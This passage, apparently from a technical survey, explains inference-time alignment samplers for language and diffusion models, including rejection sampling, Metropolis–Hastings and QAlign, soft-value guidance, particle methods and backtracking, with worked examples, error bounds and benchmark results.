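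Sampling can therefore take very many queries even when the KL divergence is small. Suppose the ideal model gives a certain kind of output 10 per cent of the time, and the base model gives it once in 20 million tries. The KL divergence is only 1.36, less than the 2.09 of the running example. A million draws include such an output with probability at most 0.05, so every selection rule is still at least 0.05 away from the target. Huang and colleagues use capped rejection sampling to analyse best-of-N and as part of their own algorithm, which replaces the KL penalty with chi-squared regularisation.

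Long outputs make large ratios common. If an answer has three independent parts, each like the running example, and their rewards add up, the largest ratio is 60³, so exact rejection sampling takes 216,000 draws on average. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, study approximate sampling in a similar case, where a response repeats the same small problem many times. The number of draws must grow roughly as the exponential of the target distribution's KL divergence from the base distribution, and therefore exponentially with length. Near that threshold, even a selection rule with full knowledge of both distributions leaves some error.

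### A Markov chain over answers

A Markov chain sampler keeps a current answer and repeatedly considers replacing it. In the simplest version, the sampler draws a fresh answer x from the base model and replaces the current answer y with probability

min(1, exp((r(x) − r(y))/α))

This is a case of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It compares two rewards, so the user does not need to know r_max. In the running example, the algorithm moves from a bad answer to a good one with probability 0.01 per step, and from a good answer to a bad one with probability 0.99 × e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067. Moves in the two directions balance when 60 per cent of answers are good, as in the ideal aligned model.

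After 60 draws, including the starting answer, the chain's success rate is 0.38, which equals ExpBoN's and exceeds soft best-of-60's 0.34. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that the chain is at least as close to the target as soft best-of-N with the same number of draws, under a broad family of measures that includes total variation and KL divergence in both directions. Their application combines several fine-tuned models, but the theorem also covers reward tilts. The practical gain may be slight. On full answers to grade-school maths problems, the two methods' accuracies differed by at most 0.14 percentage points. Because the proposals do not depend on the current answer, the user can generate them all in parallel and run the chain afterwards.

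In this version, each step has at least a 1/M chance of replacing the current answer, whatever it is, with an exact draw from the ideal model. Each step therefore multiplies the remaining error by at most 1 − 1/M, the same rate as for capped rejection sampling.

### QAlign

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, introduce QAlign, which redraws only part of the current answer. It picks a position uniformly at random, keeps the text before it, and has the base model write a new ending. It then accepts the new answer x in place of y with probability

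min(1, exp((r(x) − r(y))/α) · length(y)/length(x))

The base model's probabilities cancel because the base model wrote the ending. The length ratio corrects for the choice of position, since any given position is less likely to be chosen in a longer answer. At equal reward, a proposal twice as long as the current answer is accepted half the time. QAlign needs no token probabilities, so it can run through a commercial interface that continues a given text, although Faria and Smith tested it only on open-weight models.

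As the number of steps grows, the distribution of the current answer converges to the ideal aligned model's, regardless of the starting answer. Each step redraws half an answer on average, so a chain of 1,024 answers has an effective N of about 512. But each step depends on the one before it, so even a user with many processors has to wait for the whole chain.

Faria and Smith take a majority vote over the final answers in the chain instead of returning the last one. For open-ended tasks, they return the response that overlaps most with the others. Their experiments therefore test sampling and voting together. The fairest comparison is with weighted majority voting, which draws independent answers and weights each vote by exp(r/α), because both methods approximate a vote under the same ideal model.

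The main experiment used Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, with a general-purpose reward model. The last column shows results for majority voting with a version of Tülu 3 fine-tuned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Every method used 1,024 answers per question, and the scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Weighted majority vote | QAlign | DPO, majority vote |
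|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

QAlign beats weighted voting by 7.9 points on average, but more than half of that lead comes from IFEval, a test of following detailed instructions, where weighted voting did unusually badly. On the other four benchmarks, the average lead is 3.3 points. QAlign also has a higher average than the fine-tuned model because of its results on MATH500 and TruthfulQA, but the fine-tuned model is slightly ahead on the other three benchmarks.

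For the same number of answers, QAlign generates about half as many tokens, so Faria and Smith also plot average error against floating-point operations. The fine-tuned model with voting starts with lower error than QAlign but levels off sooner and ends slightly worse. This comparison leaves out the compute used for fine-tuning. In a separate test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B used a reward model trained for the task. Best-of-N had lower error than QAlign at smaller budgets, but its error began to rise at larger ones, while QAlign's kept falling. On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in those problems and adds irrelevant clauses, the reward model was less reliable, and QAlign only matched plain majority voting, even with a large budget.

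### How many steps convergence takes

These scores do not measure how close the chains came to the ideal aligned model. Faria and Smith prove that the chain converges in the limit, but do not say how many steps it needs to get close. They chose α so that the chain accepted about half of its proposals on 128 training problems, and argue that this keeps it from getting stuck. But acceptance rates can be misleading. In the running example with whole-answer proposals, the chain accepts 41 per cent of proposals once it has converged, but nearly all of these replace one bad answer with another. Fewer than one step in 100 changes a good answer to a bad one or a bad answer to a good one.

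The whole-answer case gives a crude guarantee for QAlign. If all answers have L tokens, QAlign redraws the entire answer with probability 1/L, so each step has at least a 1/(L·M) chance of producing an exact draw. For 1,000-token answers and M = 60, the error falls by a factor of e every 60,000 steps at worst. Rejection sampling needs 60 draws on average to produce an exact answer. QAlign is therefore useful only if it converges much faster than this worst case on real prompts, and how much faster is unknown.

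Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, study a chain with the same kind of proposal but a different target, which favours answers to which the base model already assigns high probability. They observe that a few early choices, such as the method of proof, often determine the rest of an answer, and that a random cut usually comes too late to change them. In a simplified model where answers form a symmetric tree of choices, they prove that the number of steps the chain needs grows at least in proportion to T/b, where T is the answer's length and b is the position of the first choice.

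The effect could be severe in the running example. Suppose the tenth token alone determines whether a 1,000-token answer is good. Only one proposal in 100 revisits that token, and only one in 100 of those gets it right, so a chain that starts with a bad answer needs 10,000 steps on average to find a good one. But if an answer goes wrong only near the end, QAlign can keep the opening and repair the ending, whereas rejection sampling has to start again.

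Zhou and colleagues propose cutting more often where the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps. In their tree model, the number of steps then depends on the number of choices in an answer instead of its length. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 67.4 to 71.9 per cent. But the method requires the model's next-token probabilities, which QAlign does not need, and the theorem does not cover reward tilts. *Reasoning with Sampling: Your Base Model Is Smarter Than You Think* (2025), which introduced the sampler that Zhou and colleagues modify, warns that a poor starting point or proposal can make the number of steps exponentially large, especially for long texts. Users also cannot easily tell whether a running chain has converged, since one stuck among similar answers can look the same.

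## Guiding each step of generation

Best-of-N and rejection sampling score an output only when it is complete, so they generate every bad answer in full. But language models and diffusion models generate in steps. If the first 50 tokens of a 1,000-token proof commit it to a method that cannot work, a sampler that detects this can drop the proof there and avoid generating the other 950. In this section, a query is one generation step, so an ordinary output with T steps takes T queries.

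Suppose the running example now has two steps. The first step enters branch A with probability 0.1 and branch B otherwise. The second step gives a good answer with probability 0.1 from A and never from B. The base model's success rate is still 0.01, and the ideal aligned model's success rate at α = 0.2 is still 0.60.

### The soft value of a partial output

Reward functions usually apply only to finished outputs, so the sampler needs another way to score unfinished ones. The soft value of a partial output s is

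V(s) = log E_p₀[exp(r(x)/α) | s]

where the average covers all the ways in which the base model might complete s. Before the first step, V equals log Z. For a finished output, it equals r(x)/α. (Uehara and colleagues multiply this quantity by α, which puts it in the same units as the reward.)

In branch A, one completion in ten has weight 148.4 and the others have weight 1, so the average is 15.74 and the soft value is 2.76. In branch B, every completion has weight 1, so the soft value is 0.

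In units of reward, the soft value of A is 0.2 × 2.76 = 0.55, although the base model's expected reward from A is only 0.1. The soft value is higher because the second step will also be tilted. Once in A, the ideal aligned model gives a good answer 94 per cent of the time. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the soft value as an interpolation between the expected reward and the maximum reward. When α is very large, the soft value of A is close to 0.1, and it rises towards 1 as α approaches zero.

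Some methods score partial outputs by expected reward instead. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), for example, defines the value of a partial text as the expected reward if the base model finishes it. This value is easier to estimate, but using it leads to a different distribution. In the example, a sampler that tilted the first step by expected reward divided by α would enter A with probability 0.15 and give a good answer 15 per cent of the time, a quarter of the ideal model's rate.

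### Why tilted steps give the ideal aligned model

Write s_t for the partial output after t steps, with s_0 as the starting point and s_T as the finished output x. Averaging over the next step and then over everything after it is the same as averaging over all completions at once. This gives the soft Bellman equation:

exp V(s_{t−1}) = E_p₀[exp V(s_t) | s_{t−1}]

Now tilt each step of the base model by the soft value of the partial output it leads to:

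p⋆(s_t | s_{t−1}) = p₀(s_t | s_{t−1}) · exp(V(s_t) − V(s_{t−1}))

The soft Bellman equation guarantees that these probabilities sum to one. To get the probability of a whole path, multiply all T steps together. Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain:

p₀(s_1, …, s_T) · exp(V(s_T) − V(s_0)) = p₀(s_1, …, s_T) · exp(r(x)/α) / Z

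When a language model writes from left to right, the finished text determines the path, so the right-hand side is already the exponential tilt. In a diffusion model, many paths can lead to the same output x. The factor exp(r(x)/α)/Z is the same for all of them, so adding up their probabilities gives p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/α)/Z, which is p⋆(x).

In the example, the weights of the two branches are 0.1 × 15.74 = 1.57 for A and 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 for B. The tilted first step therefore enters A with probability 1.57/2.47, or about 0.64. From A, the tilted second step gives a good answer with probability 14.84/15.74, or 0.94. The product is 0.60, which matches the probability of a good answer under the tilted distribution.

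The result requires a soft value for every partial output that the sampler might consider. Fine-tuning can avoid this requirement. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) compares two objectives for training language models toward the same target. The token-level objective needs soft values at every prefix, while the response-level one needs only the reward of the finished response and one soft value for the prompt. A sampler that drops bad outputs early still needs soft values for partial outputs.

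### Estimating soft values from completed outputs

The most direct estimate comes from letting the base model complete the partial output several times, averaging exp(r/α) over these roll-outs, and taking the logarithm. According to *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026), roll-out estimates tend to be unstable and have high variance. Ten roll-outs from branch A contain no good answer 35 per cent of the time, and A then looks exactly like B. Roll-outs also use up the queries that stepwise guidance is supposed to save.

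Another estimate needs no training. At each step, a diffusion model already predicts the finished output, and the user can score this prediction. Uehara and colleagues call this the posterior mean approximation. But it can miss rare successes. Nine in ten completions of A are bad, so a single predicted completion would probably score 0, as would one from B.

The user can estimate the soft value by training a value model on completed outputs, and this estimate improves with data. The user generates outputs from the base model, records the partial output after each step, and labels each partial output with exp(r/α), where r is the reward of the finished output. A model trained by least squares learns the average label for each partial output, and the logarithm of that average is the soft value. A model trained on r learns the expected reward instead of the soft value. Madhow and colleagues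 point out that such shortcuts leave an error that more data cannot remove, so they use the exponential labels in their theory. In one of their experiments, however, they train the value model on normalised rewards without the exponential.

Uehara and colleagues also describe soft Q-learning, which works backwards from the finished output and fits each step's value to the estimated value one step later. This avoids relying on a single final reward for each label, but errors in the later values carry over to the earlier ones.

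For the LLaDA story task, in which three sentences had to begin with A, B and C, Madhow and colleagues fine-tuned an 82-million-parameter language model on 5,000 LLaDA generations to serve as the value model. Given a partly generated story, it predicts the probability of each possible final reward: 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The soft value at any α can be computed from these four probabilities, so users can change the temperature without retraining the value model.

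The amount of data needed depends on how often the base model succeeds. In the two-step example, 5,000 base-model outputs include about 500 from branch A and 50 good answers. A sampler using these outputs to estimate the value of A would typically have a success rate within about three percentage points of 0.60. With 100 outputs, there is a 37 per cent chance that none is a good answer. The sampler would then assign both branches the same value and enter A only one time in ten.

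### How estimation errors reach the final output

Let p̂ be the distribution that results from tilting every step exactly, but by estimated soft values. Theorem 3.1 of Madhow and colleagues bounds its distance from the ideal aligned model. Suppose reward/α always lies between −B and B, and let ε_t be the root-mean-square error of the estimated values after step t, measured on partial outputs from the base model. Then

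TV(p̂, p⋆) ≤ (e^(2B)/2) · √(Σ ε_t²)

where the sum runs over all steps.

The proof splits the KL divergence between the two generation processes into one term per step. Two inequalities each contribute a factor of e^(2B). First, the ideal aligned model can reach a partial output up to e^(2B) times as often as the base model does, so an error that is rare in the training data may be common during guided generation. Second, the tilt can magnify an error's effect within a step by up to the same factor. The two factors multiply to e^(4B), and applying Pinsker's inequality takes the square root, which leaves e^(2B) in the final bound.

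In the running example, reward/α runs from 0 to 5. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the ideal aligned model, so we can shift this range to −2.5 to 2.5, which gives B = 2.5 and e^(2B) = 148. Guaranteeing a distance of 0.05 for an output with 100 steps would then require a root-mean-square error below 0.00007 at every step. At α = 0.1, e^(2B) is about 22,000 and the permitted error falls to 0.0000005. The number of steps, T, matters much less, because equal errors at every step add up only as the square root of T.

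The actual error can be far smaller than the bound. If the estimated value of A is too low by 0.1 and everything else is exact, the true distance is 0.023, but the bound is 2.3, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. I would therefore use the theorem as a proof that good estimates are sufficient and as a warning about strong alignment, but not to predict a sampler's error.

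The LLaDA experiment shows that the errors can still be large in practice. The base model met all three letter constraints in 52 per cent of its stories. At α = 0.1, a story that misses one letter has only 0.036 times the weight of one that meets all three, so the ideal aligned model would meet all three about 97 per cent of the time or more. The sampler that matched its estimated target exactly met them 83 per cent of the time, so its total variation distance from the ideal model was roughly 0.14 or more. Reducing that distance would have required better values or a method that repairs value errors during generation, because more queries at each step could not have helped.

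Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, add a bound on the amount of training data needed. Halving the error in the estimated values takes about four times as many completed outputs. Their bound on the final distribution has the same exponential factor and the same square root of T. The data bound assumes that a linear model on fixed features can represent the exponentials of the soft values exactly. In their preliminary tests, neural networks led to fewer bad outcomes than linear models, so they used neural networks in the remaining experiments, which the data bound does not cover.

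Liang and Yu mainly study targets that penalise the worst outcomes more heavily. The generation steps stay the same and only the soft values change, but the guarantee becomes much weaker. If the target depends only on the average of the worst 20 per cent of outcomes, the exponent is five times as large. For rewards between 0 and 1 at α = 0.2, the factor rises from e⁵ to e²⁵, or about 72 billion.

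### Rejection sampling at every step

Even with perfect soft values, the sampler has to draw from the tilted steps. This is easy if the next step has few options and the user can see their probabilities. In this case, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* multiplies each option's probability by the exponential of its estimated value and draws from the rescaled probabilities. In the two-step example, reading the base model's probabilities once would be enough to choose between A and B.

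For discrete diffusion models, Uehara and colleagues note that the number of options at each step can be far smaller than the number of possible outputs. A protein with 100 positions and 20 possible amino acids at each has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, but each step effectively has only 20 × 100, or 2,000, options. The user still needs a value for each option and access to the probabilities.

A user who can only draw steps can apply rejection sampling to each one. Given estimated soft values V̂, the sampler draws a next step from the base model and accepts it with probability

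exp(V̂(s_t) − r_max/α)

The procedure redraws each step until it accepts a draw, then moves on and never goes back. The constant r_max/α is the same at every step and for every partial output. Madhow and colleagues prove that this procedure samples exactly from p̂, by the same argument as for whole outputs.

They also bound the number of queries. With reward/α between −B and B, the acceptance probability is never below e^(−2B), so on average each step takes at most e^(2B) draws and an output of T steps takes at most e^(2B) · T. For the two-step example, this bound is 297 queries. The actual number with exact soft values is as follows.

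| Step | How often the sampler gets there | Acceptance probability | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 1.00 | 0.017 | 60 |
| Second step, from A | 0.64 | 0.106 | 9.4 |
| Second step, from B | 0.36 | 0.0067 | 148 |

The second step takes 0.64 × 9.4 + 0.36 × 148 = 60 draws on average, so the total is 120 queries. Whole-output rejection sampling also takes 120 queries, because it needs 60 outputs of two steps each.

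Guiding each step takes as much computation on average as ordinary rejection sampling, for any reward function and any number of steps, provided that the soft values are exact. From a partial output s, the average number of draws for the next step is exp(r_max/α) / exp V(s). The ideal aligned model reaches s with probability p₀(s) · exp V(s) / Z. Multiplying the two cancels the soft value, and summing over all partial outputs at a given step gives exp(r_max/α) / Z. This average is the same at every step and equals the number of whole outputs that ordinary rejection sampling needs.

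The table shows how rejections add to the number of queries. From B, every continuation is equally bad, so the sampler could accept the first one without changing the distribution. But it compares each continuation with the best possible finished answer and rejects it 147 times out of 148. At the first step, the sampler also accepts A, the better branch, only 11 per cent of the time, because even A has a much lower soft value than a finished good answer.

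A separate constant for each step would solve only part of this. After the first step, no partial output has a higher soft value than A, so the sampler could use 2.76 as the bound there and accept A every time. The first step would then take 6.4 draws instead of 60. But the second step would still average 60 draws, because a bound that suits A is far too high for B. To use fewer queries there, the sampler needs a bound that depends on the partial output it has reached.

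With inaccurate values, step-by-step rejection can take more queries than sampling whole outputs. If the sampler in the example used expected rewards to choose the branch, it would need 266 queries instead of 120, because it would enter B more often and then need 148 draws there.

Something similar probably happened in the LLaDA experiment. The base model wrote a perfect story 52 per cent of the time, and a whole-output sampler always accepts a perfect story, so that sampler would need at most 1.9 outputs on average at any α. The step-by-step sampler had an effective N of 12.6 at α = 0.1, with a margin of error of 3.6. The two numbers would be equal with exact soft values, so errors in the estimates probably caused the difference. If the step-by-step sampler accepts a partial story whose estimated value is too high, nearly every continuation may have a much lower estimate, and the sampler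 cannot go back.

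## Particle methods, backtracking and errors in the value estimates

Two kinds of sampler can recover after accepting a bad step. Particle methods advance many partial outputs at once and copy the better ones. Backtracking samplers keep a single partial output but can delete its latest steps. Both rely on estimated soft values V̂ and are easier to describe using U(s) = exp V̂(s), the estimated weight of a partial output s. In the two-step example, the exact weights are 15.74 for branch A and 1 for branch B. As before, a query is one generation step.

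### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo, also known as particle filtering, keeps K partial outputs, or particles, and moves them forward together.

1. Draw K first steps from the base model.
2. Weight each particle by U(s_t)/U(s_{t−1}), its current estimated weight divided by its estimated weight one step earlier.
3. Draw K survivors from the particles, with replacement and with probability proportional to these weights. This resampling copies promising particles and drops poor ones.
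4. Extend each survivor by one new step from the base model, and go back to step 2.
5. After the last step, use the exact exp(r/α) in place of U, and return one particle chosen in proportion to the final weights.

The division in step 2 prevents double counting, because a particle's earlier weight has already affected which particles survived. If we multiply the weights along a complete path, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave exp(r(x)/α) divided by a constant. With enough particles, the output therefore follows the ideal aligned model even if the intermediate estimates are wrong, although the number of particles needed depends on how accurate those estimates are.

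Suppose a user runs ten particles on the two-step example and one enters branch A. Its weight is 15.74 and the others' weights total 9, so about six of the ten particles after resampling will be copies of it. Each copy draws its own second step, and the batch contains a good answer with probability 0.48, compared with 0.10 for ten independent outputs.

A run makes K draws at each step, so its effective N is K. The table compares success rates at equal effective N, and the particles use exact soft values. The target is 0.60.

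| K or N | Best-of-N | Soft best-of-N | Particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Like soft best-of-N, particle sampling controls strength and accuracy separately, with α setting the target and K determining how close the sampler gets to it. But K is a coarse control, because a single particle is just an ordinary draw from the base model and a second doubles the compute. Every request also takes K full generations, however easy the prompt.

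Resampling also reduces diversity. Even when all weights are equal, any two particles drawn in the same round are copies of the same particle with probability 1/K. Traced back from the end, all K particles reach a common ancestor after 2(K − 1) rounds on average. With 60 particles and resampling at each of 1,000 tokens, the 60 finished outputs would share roughly their first 880 tokens. Unequal weights make this happen faster. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Reject, Resample, Repeat* that this loss of diversity may leave best-of-N fewer distinct answers to choose from at the end of a run. A laboratory that wants a hundred different proteins should start a hundred separate runs, each requiring K generations, instead of taking a hundred particles from one run. Resampling less often, for example once per sentence, also preserves more variety.

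### How small value errors compound

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives an example in which a small error in the estimated weights badly distorts the distribution of long outputs. At each step, the base model writes a, b or c with equal probability. Any text containing c has weight zero, so the ideal aligned model writes a and b equally often. If the estimated weight is 10 per cent too high whenever the latest letter is a, a sampler that tilts every step exactly by these estimates writes a with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524, instead of 0.5.

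This bias is too small to notice over a few letters, but the total variation distance from the ideal model reaches 0.19 after 100 letters, 0.55 after 1,000 and 0.98 after 10,000. In general, an error of ε in the weights produces a distance that grows at least in proportion to ε√T until it nears its maximum. The upper bound of Madhow and colleagues in the previous section has the same √T factor, so the distance can actually grow at the rate their bound allows.

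With particles, the error largely cancels. One round of resampling gives a particle ending in *a* 1.1 times the weight it should have, and the next round divides its weight by the same factor.

An estimate can also arrive too late. In another example from the same paper, each step is a fair coin flip and every head increases reward/α by 1, so the ideal model produces heads 73 per cent of the time. Suppose the estimate after each flip is the correct value from before that flip. This estimate is always within a factor of two of the correct value, but it gives heads and tails the same weight, so the stepwise sampler produces heads only half the time, as it would with no guidance. The next estimate reflects whether the last flip was heads or tails, but a sampler can use this only if it can still drop or undo that flip.

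Errors in the value estimates do not grow with length if the estimates satisfy the soft Bellman equation. Such estimates are the exact soft values for some slightly different reward, so stepwise sampling reaches that reward's ideal model exactly. This could explain why value functions that satisfy the equation by construction have sometimes guided generation better than ones trained by regression.

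### Bellman error and exponential cost

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) measures how far the estimates depart from the soft Bellman equation. The paper compares the estimated weight U(s_t) with the average of U(s_{t+1}) over the base model's next steps. The Bellman error is at most ε if, for every partial output, these two quantities are within a factor of 1 + ε of each other. The paper also assumes that U grows or shrinks by at most a factor of L at each step, and that the final reward is exact.

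For a single output with exactly tilted steps, Zhu and Lu prove that the total variation distance from the target is at most 2Tε. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't support their conclusion that the method cannot reach an accuracy of δ if ε is δ/(2T) or more. In the letter example, the Bellman error ε is about 0.05. At 100 letters, the bound is 10, which is vacuous because total variation distance never exceeds 1. The actual distance is 0.19, although their rule would require ε below 0.001 for an accuracy of 0.2.

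Their lower bounds are more informative, since they apply to any sampler that draws steps from the base model, reads the estimated weights and returns only outputs it has drawn. Suppose such a sampler must come within 1/3 of the target on every problem that satisfies the assumptions. Up to constant factors, its running time must then be at least

- L^(2T/3) if only the limit L on each step's change is known;
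- (1 + ε)^(2T/3) if the Bellman error is also at most ε.

In the proof, the good outputs are hidden behind a secret sequence of 2T/3 choices. The sampler can find this sequence only by trying sequences, so its chance of success is at most the number of attempts divided by the number of possible sequences. With L = 2 and 60 steps, the first bound is about a trillion. With a Bellman error of 0.05, the second bound is 7 at 60 steps and about 130 trillion at 1,000 steps. If the error shrinks with length as 1/T, the second bound stays below 2 at any length.

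Zhu and Lu also prove that particle sampling, with steps drawn from the base model, comes within δ of the target if

K ≥ L⁶ · T · (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

When ε is of order 1/T, the exponential factor stays bounded, so the number of particles grows in proportion to T and the total work in proportion to T². The table shows both bounds for T = 100 and L = 2, with δ = 0.05 in the last column.

| Bellman error ε | Lower bound for any sampler, up to a constant | Particles that suffice |
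|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 116,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 24 million |
| 0.05 | 26 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |

The exponents, 2T/3 and about 6T, differ by a factor of nine, so a user cannot choose K from these results. In the two-step example with exact values, L is 15.7 and the formula gives 300 million particles for a distance of 0.05, although about 75 are enough. The theorems do show that value estimates can reduce the number of queries from exponential to polynomial, and that for long outputs the estimates must be very consistent from one step to the next.

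Halving δ doubles the number of particles. Zhu and Lu reduce this increase by combining guided generation with the Metropolis–Hastings chain described earlier. To propose a new output, the sampler draws a pool of candidates at each step, picks one in proportion to U, and records the pool's average weight. It then accepts or rejects the finished output. The acceptance rule compares the new output with the current one by how far the pool averages along each departed from the preceding estimates. In effect, this corrects for the Bellman error that each output has accumulated.

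With pools of order T², the chain has a fixed chance of accepting each proposal, so the error shrinks by a constant factor per proposal. The total time is of order L·T³, up to logarithmic factors, with a probability the user can push close to one. Reducing the error tenfold takes a fixed number of additional proposals, whereas the particle bound requires ten times as many particles. For moderate accuracy and long outputs, though, the extra factor of T may cancel this advantage.

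### Two conditions for particle sampling

A limit on the Bellman error at every possible partial output is a strict requirement for a trained model. Golowich and colleagues replace it with a requirement on averages and prove that particle sampling works under two conditions.

- **Coverage at each step.** The ideal aligned model is never more than C times as likely as the base model to take a given next step. In the two-step example, C is 9.4.
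- **Accurate intermediate targets.** Weighting the base model's partial outputs by U gives a distribution close to the one that the exact weights would give. At each length, the chi-squared divergence between the exact distribution and the estimated one is at most D.

If the final reward is exact, the total variation distance from the ideal aligned model is then at most

T · √(C(1 + D)/K)

The divergence in the second condition is the average ratio of estimated to exact weight, multiplied by the average of the inverse ratio, minus 1. Both averages are over partial outputs of the ideal aligned model. In the letter example, the divergence is 1.05 × 0.955 − 1, or about 0.002, at every length. The error that ruins stepwise sampling over 10,000 letters therefore raises the required number of particles by less than one per cent.

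For 100 letters and a distance of 0.05, the formula still gives 6 million particles, and this bound would require almost all of them even if the estimates were perfect. For the two-step example it gives 15,000, which is far fewer than Zhu and Lu's 300 million but 200 times as many as are actually needed. Badly wrong estimates can make D infinite. Golowich and colleagues show that if such errors affect only rare partial outputs, the user can instead add the probability of those outputs to the error.

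The particle method itself accounts for some of the queries. Even with perfect values and C = 2, ordinary particle sampling needs at least on the order of √T particles, although a single particle would be enough if each step were drawn exactly from the tilted distribution. The extra particles are needed because normalising the weights makes each particle's survival depend on the rest of the batch. Golowich and colleagues remove this dependence with rejection sampling. Their variant picks a survivor at random, draws its next step, and accepts the result with probability U(s_t)/(η·U(s_{t−1})), where the constant η keeps this probability from exceeding 1. It repeats this until it has accepted K particles. With K = 1, this is stepwise rejection sampling, and with more particles it also corrects value errors. In the letter example, the number of particles needed for the guarantee falls from 6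 million to about 9,000. Each particle takes up to 1.65 draws per step on average when η is 1.65, its smallest valid value here.

Golowich and colleagues study particle methods that choose survivors without looking at later estimates. They show that if the estimated weights may be wrong by a factor of e³, about 20, no fixed number of particles is enough for every output length T. For sufficiently large T, log T/(4 log log T) particles are too few. This lower bound grows very slowly, while the upper bound grows as T², so the true dependence on length remains open.

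### Sampling error and accuracy on maths problems

Golowich and colleagues tested the two conditions on a task where the exact values are known. They used the small language model Qwen3-0.6B with one prompt as the base model and the same model with another prompt as the target. The exact weight of any partial text is then the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts. They measured sampling error through differences in average log-probabilities.

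In one experiment, the target was a short story, and 50 distorted value functions favoured other styles, such as a news article, early in the text. With 32 particles and 64 tokens, sampling error was larger when the value errors were larger. In another experiment, the values were exact and the target prompt varied, and sampling error rose with the divergence between the target and the base model, a proxy for coverage. Particle sampling had a lower sampling error than best-of-N across budgets from 2 to 128 particles.

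The results were different on maths problems. A Qwen2.5 model of about one billion parameters generated solutions, a 7-billion-parameter model estimated the probability that a partial solution would succeed, and the method returned the highest-scoring of 32 finished particles. Over 100 runs per problem, the particle method was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of MATH500 problems. But the comparison at equal effective N favours the particle method, because it leaves out the compute needed to score partial solutions with a value model several times larger than the generator.

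For ten of these problems, Golowich and colleagues also made the value model's scores sharper or flatter and returned a random particle. Settings with a larger estimated chi-squared divergence often had higher accuracy, contrary to what the sampling theory would suggest. They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong solutions but also eliminate some kinds of correct ones, which would make the output more likely to be correct but a worse sample from the ideal aligned model. Tuning the value model directly for accuracy therefore suits users who only need a correct answer, but it could harm those who need the full range of good outputs.

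### Backtracking as a random walk

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* introduces VGB, a sampler that can go back. It treats all partial outputs as a tree. The root is the empty output, each branch adds a step, and the leaves are finished outputs. VGB walks through this tree at random. At each move, it stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise it chooses among the neighbouring nodes, with chances proportional to

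- U(s) for deleting the last step of the current partial output s;
- p₀(s′ | s) · U(s′) for adding a step that leads to s′.

The walk can only make additions at the root and deletions at a leaf. With exact values, the soft Bellman equation makes the total weight of the additions equal to U(s), so when the walk moves from an intermediate node, it is equally likely to go forward or back.

The walk avoids compounding errors because the intermediate estimates cancel in the long run. If the link between s and its parent has strength p₀(s) · U(s), VGB chooses among links in proportion to their strength. Over time, such a walk visits each node in proportion to the total strength of its links. A leaf has only one link, with strength p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/α) because the final reward is exact. So once the walk has run long enough, whenever it is at a leaf, that leaf is a sample from the ideal aligned model.

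Suppose the estimated weight of A in the two-step example is 5 instead of 15.74. A stepwise sampler then enters A too rarely and gives a good answer 34 per cent of the time. In VGB, the wrong estimate changes only the link between the root and A. The links to the good and bad leaves keep their strengths, so the long-run success rate remains 60 per cent.

Wrong estimates do affect how long the walk takes. The main theorem assumes that U is within a factor of 1 + ε of the exact weight for every partial output. This ε can stay fixed as outputs get longer, unlike Zhu and Lu's. Under this assumption, VGB needs on the order of T²(1 + ε)⁴ moves, up to logarithmic factors, to get close to its long-run distribution. It may stop at an unfinished output, since even with exact values it spends only a fraction 1/(2T) of its time at leaves. Repeating the run until it ends at a leaf brings the total to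 about T³ moves, and making the walk wait longer at leaves would reduce this to about T².

If the user can only draw steps, each move also takes up to about C draws, where C is the coverage limit introduced above. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives the faster version an effective N of about C·T. For a 1,000-token answer with token-level steps, that is more than 1,000, while whole-output rejection sampling needs only 60 draws in the running example. Backtracking becomes worthwhile when whole outputs are much harder to find, as with the three-part answer that took 216,000 draws. Its moves also have to run one after another, whereas particle sampling needs only T rounds, and the work within each round can run in parallel.

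The paper also analyses estimates that are accurate only on average, without assuming exact final rewards, but the result is much weaker. With about T⁵ moves, VGB gives most of the ideal model's outputs at least a certain fraction of their ideal probability, and this fraction shrinks as 1/T. A user could then apply best-of-N to several VGB outputs to find one with high reward. Golowich and colleagues show that particle sampling gets close to the ideal distribution itself under the same kind of average-accuracy condition, if coverage is bounded and final rewards are exact.

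### Experiments with backtracking

In the experiments, VGB stops at the first leaf it reaches, which saves moves but loses the long-run guarantee. In the two-step example with the wrong estimate for A, the first leaf is a good answer 43 per cent of the time. This is better than the stepwise sampler's 34 per cent but well below 60 per cent.

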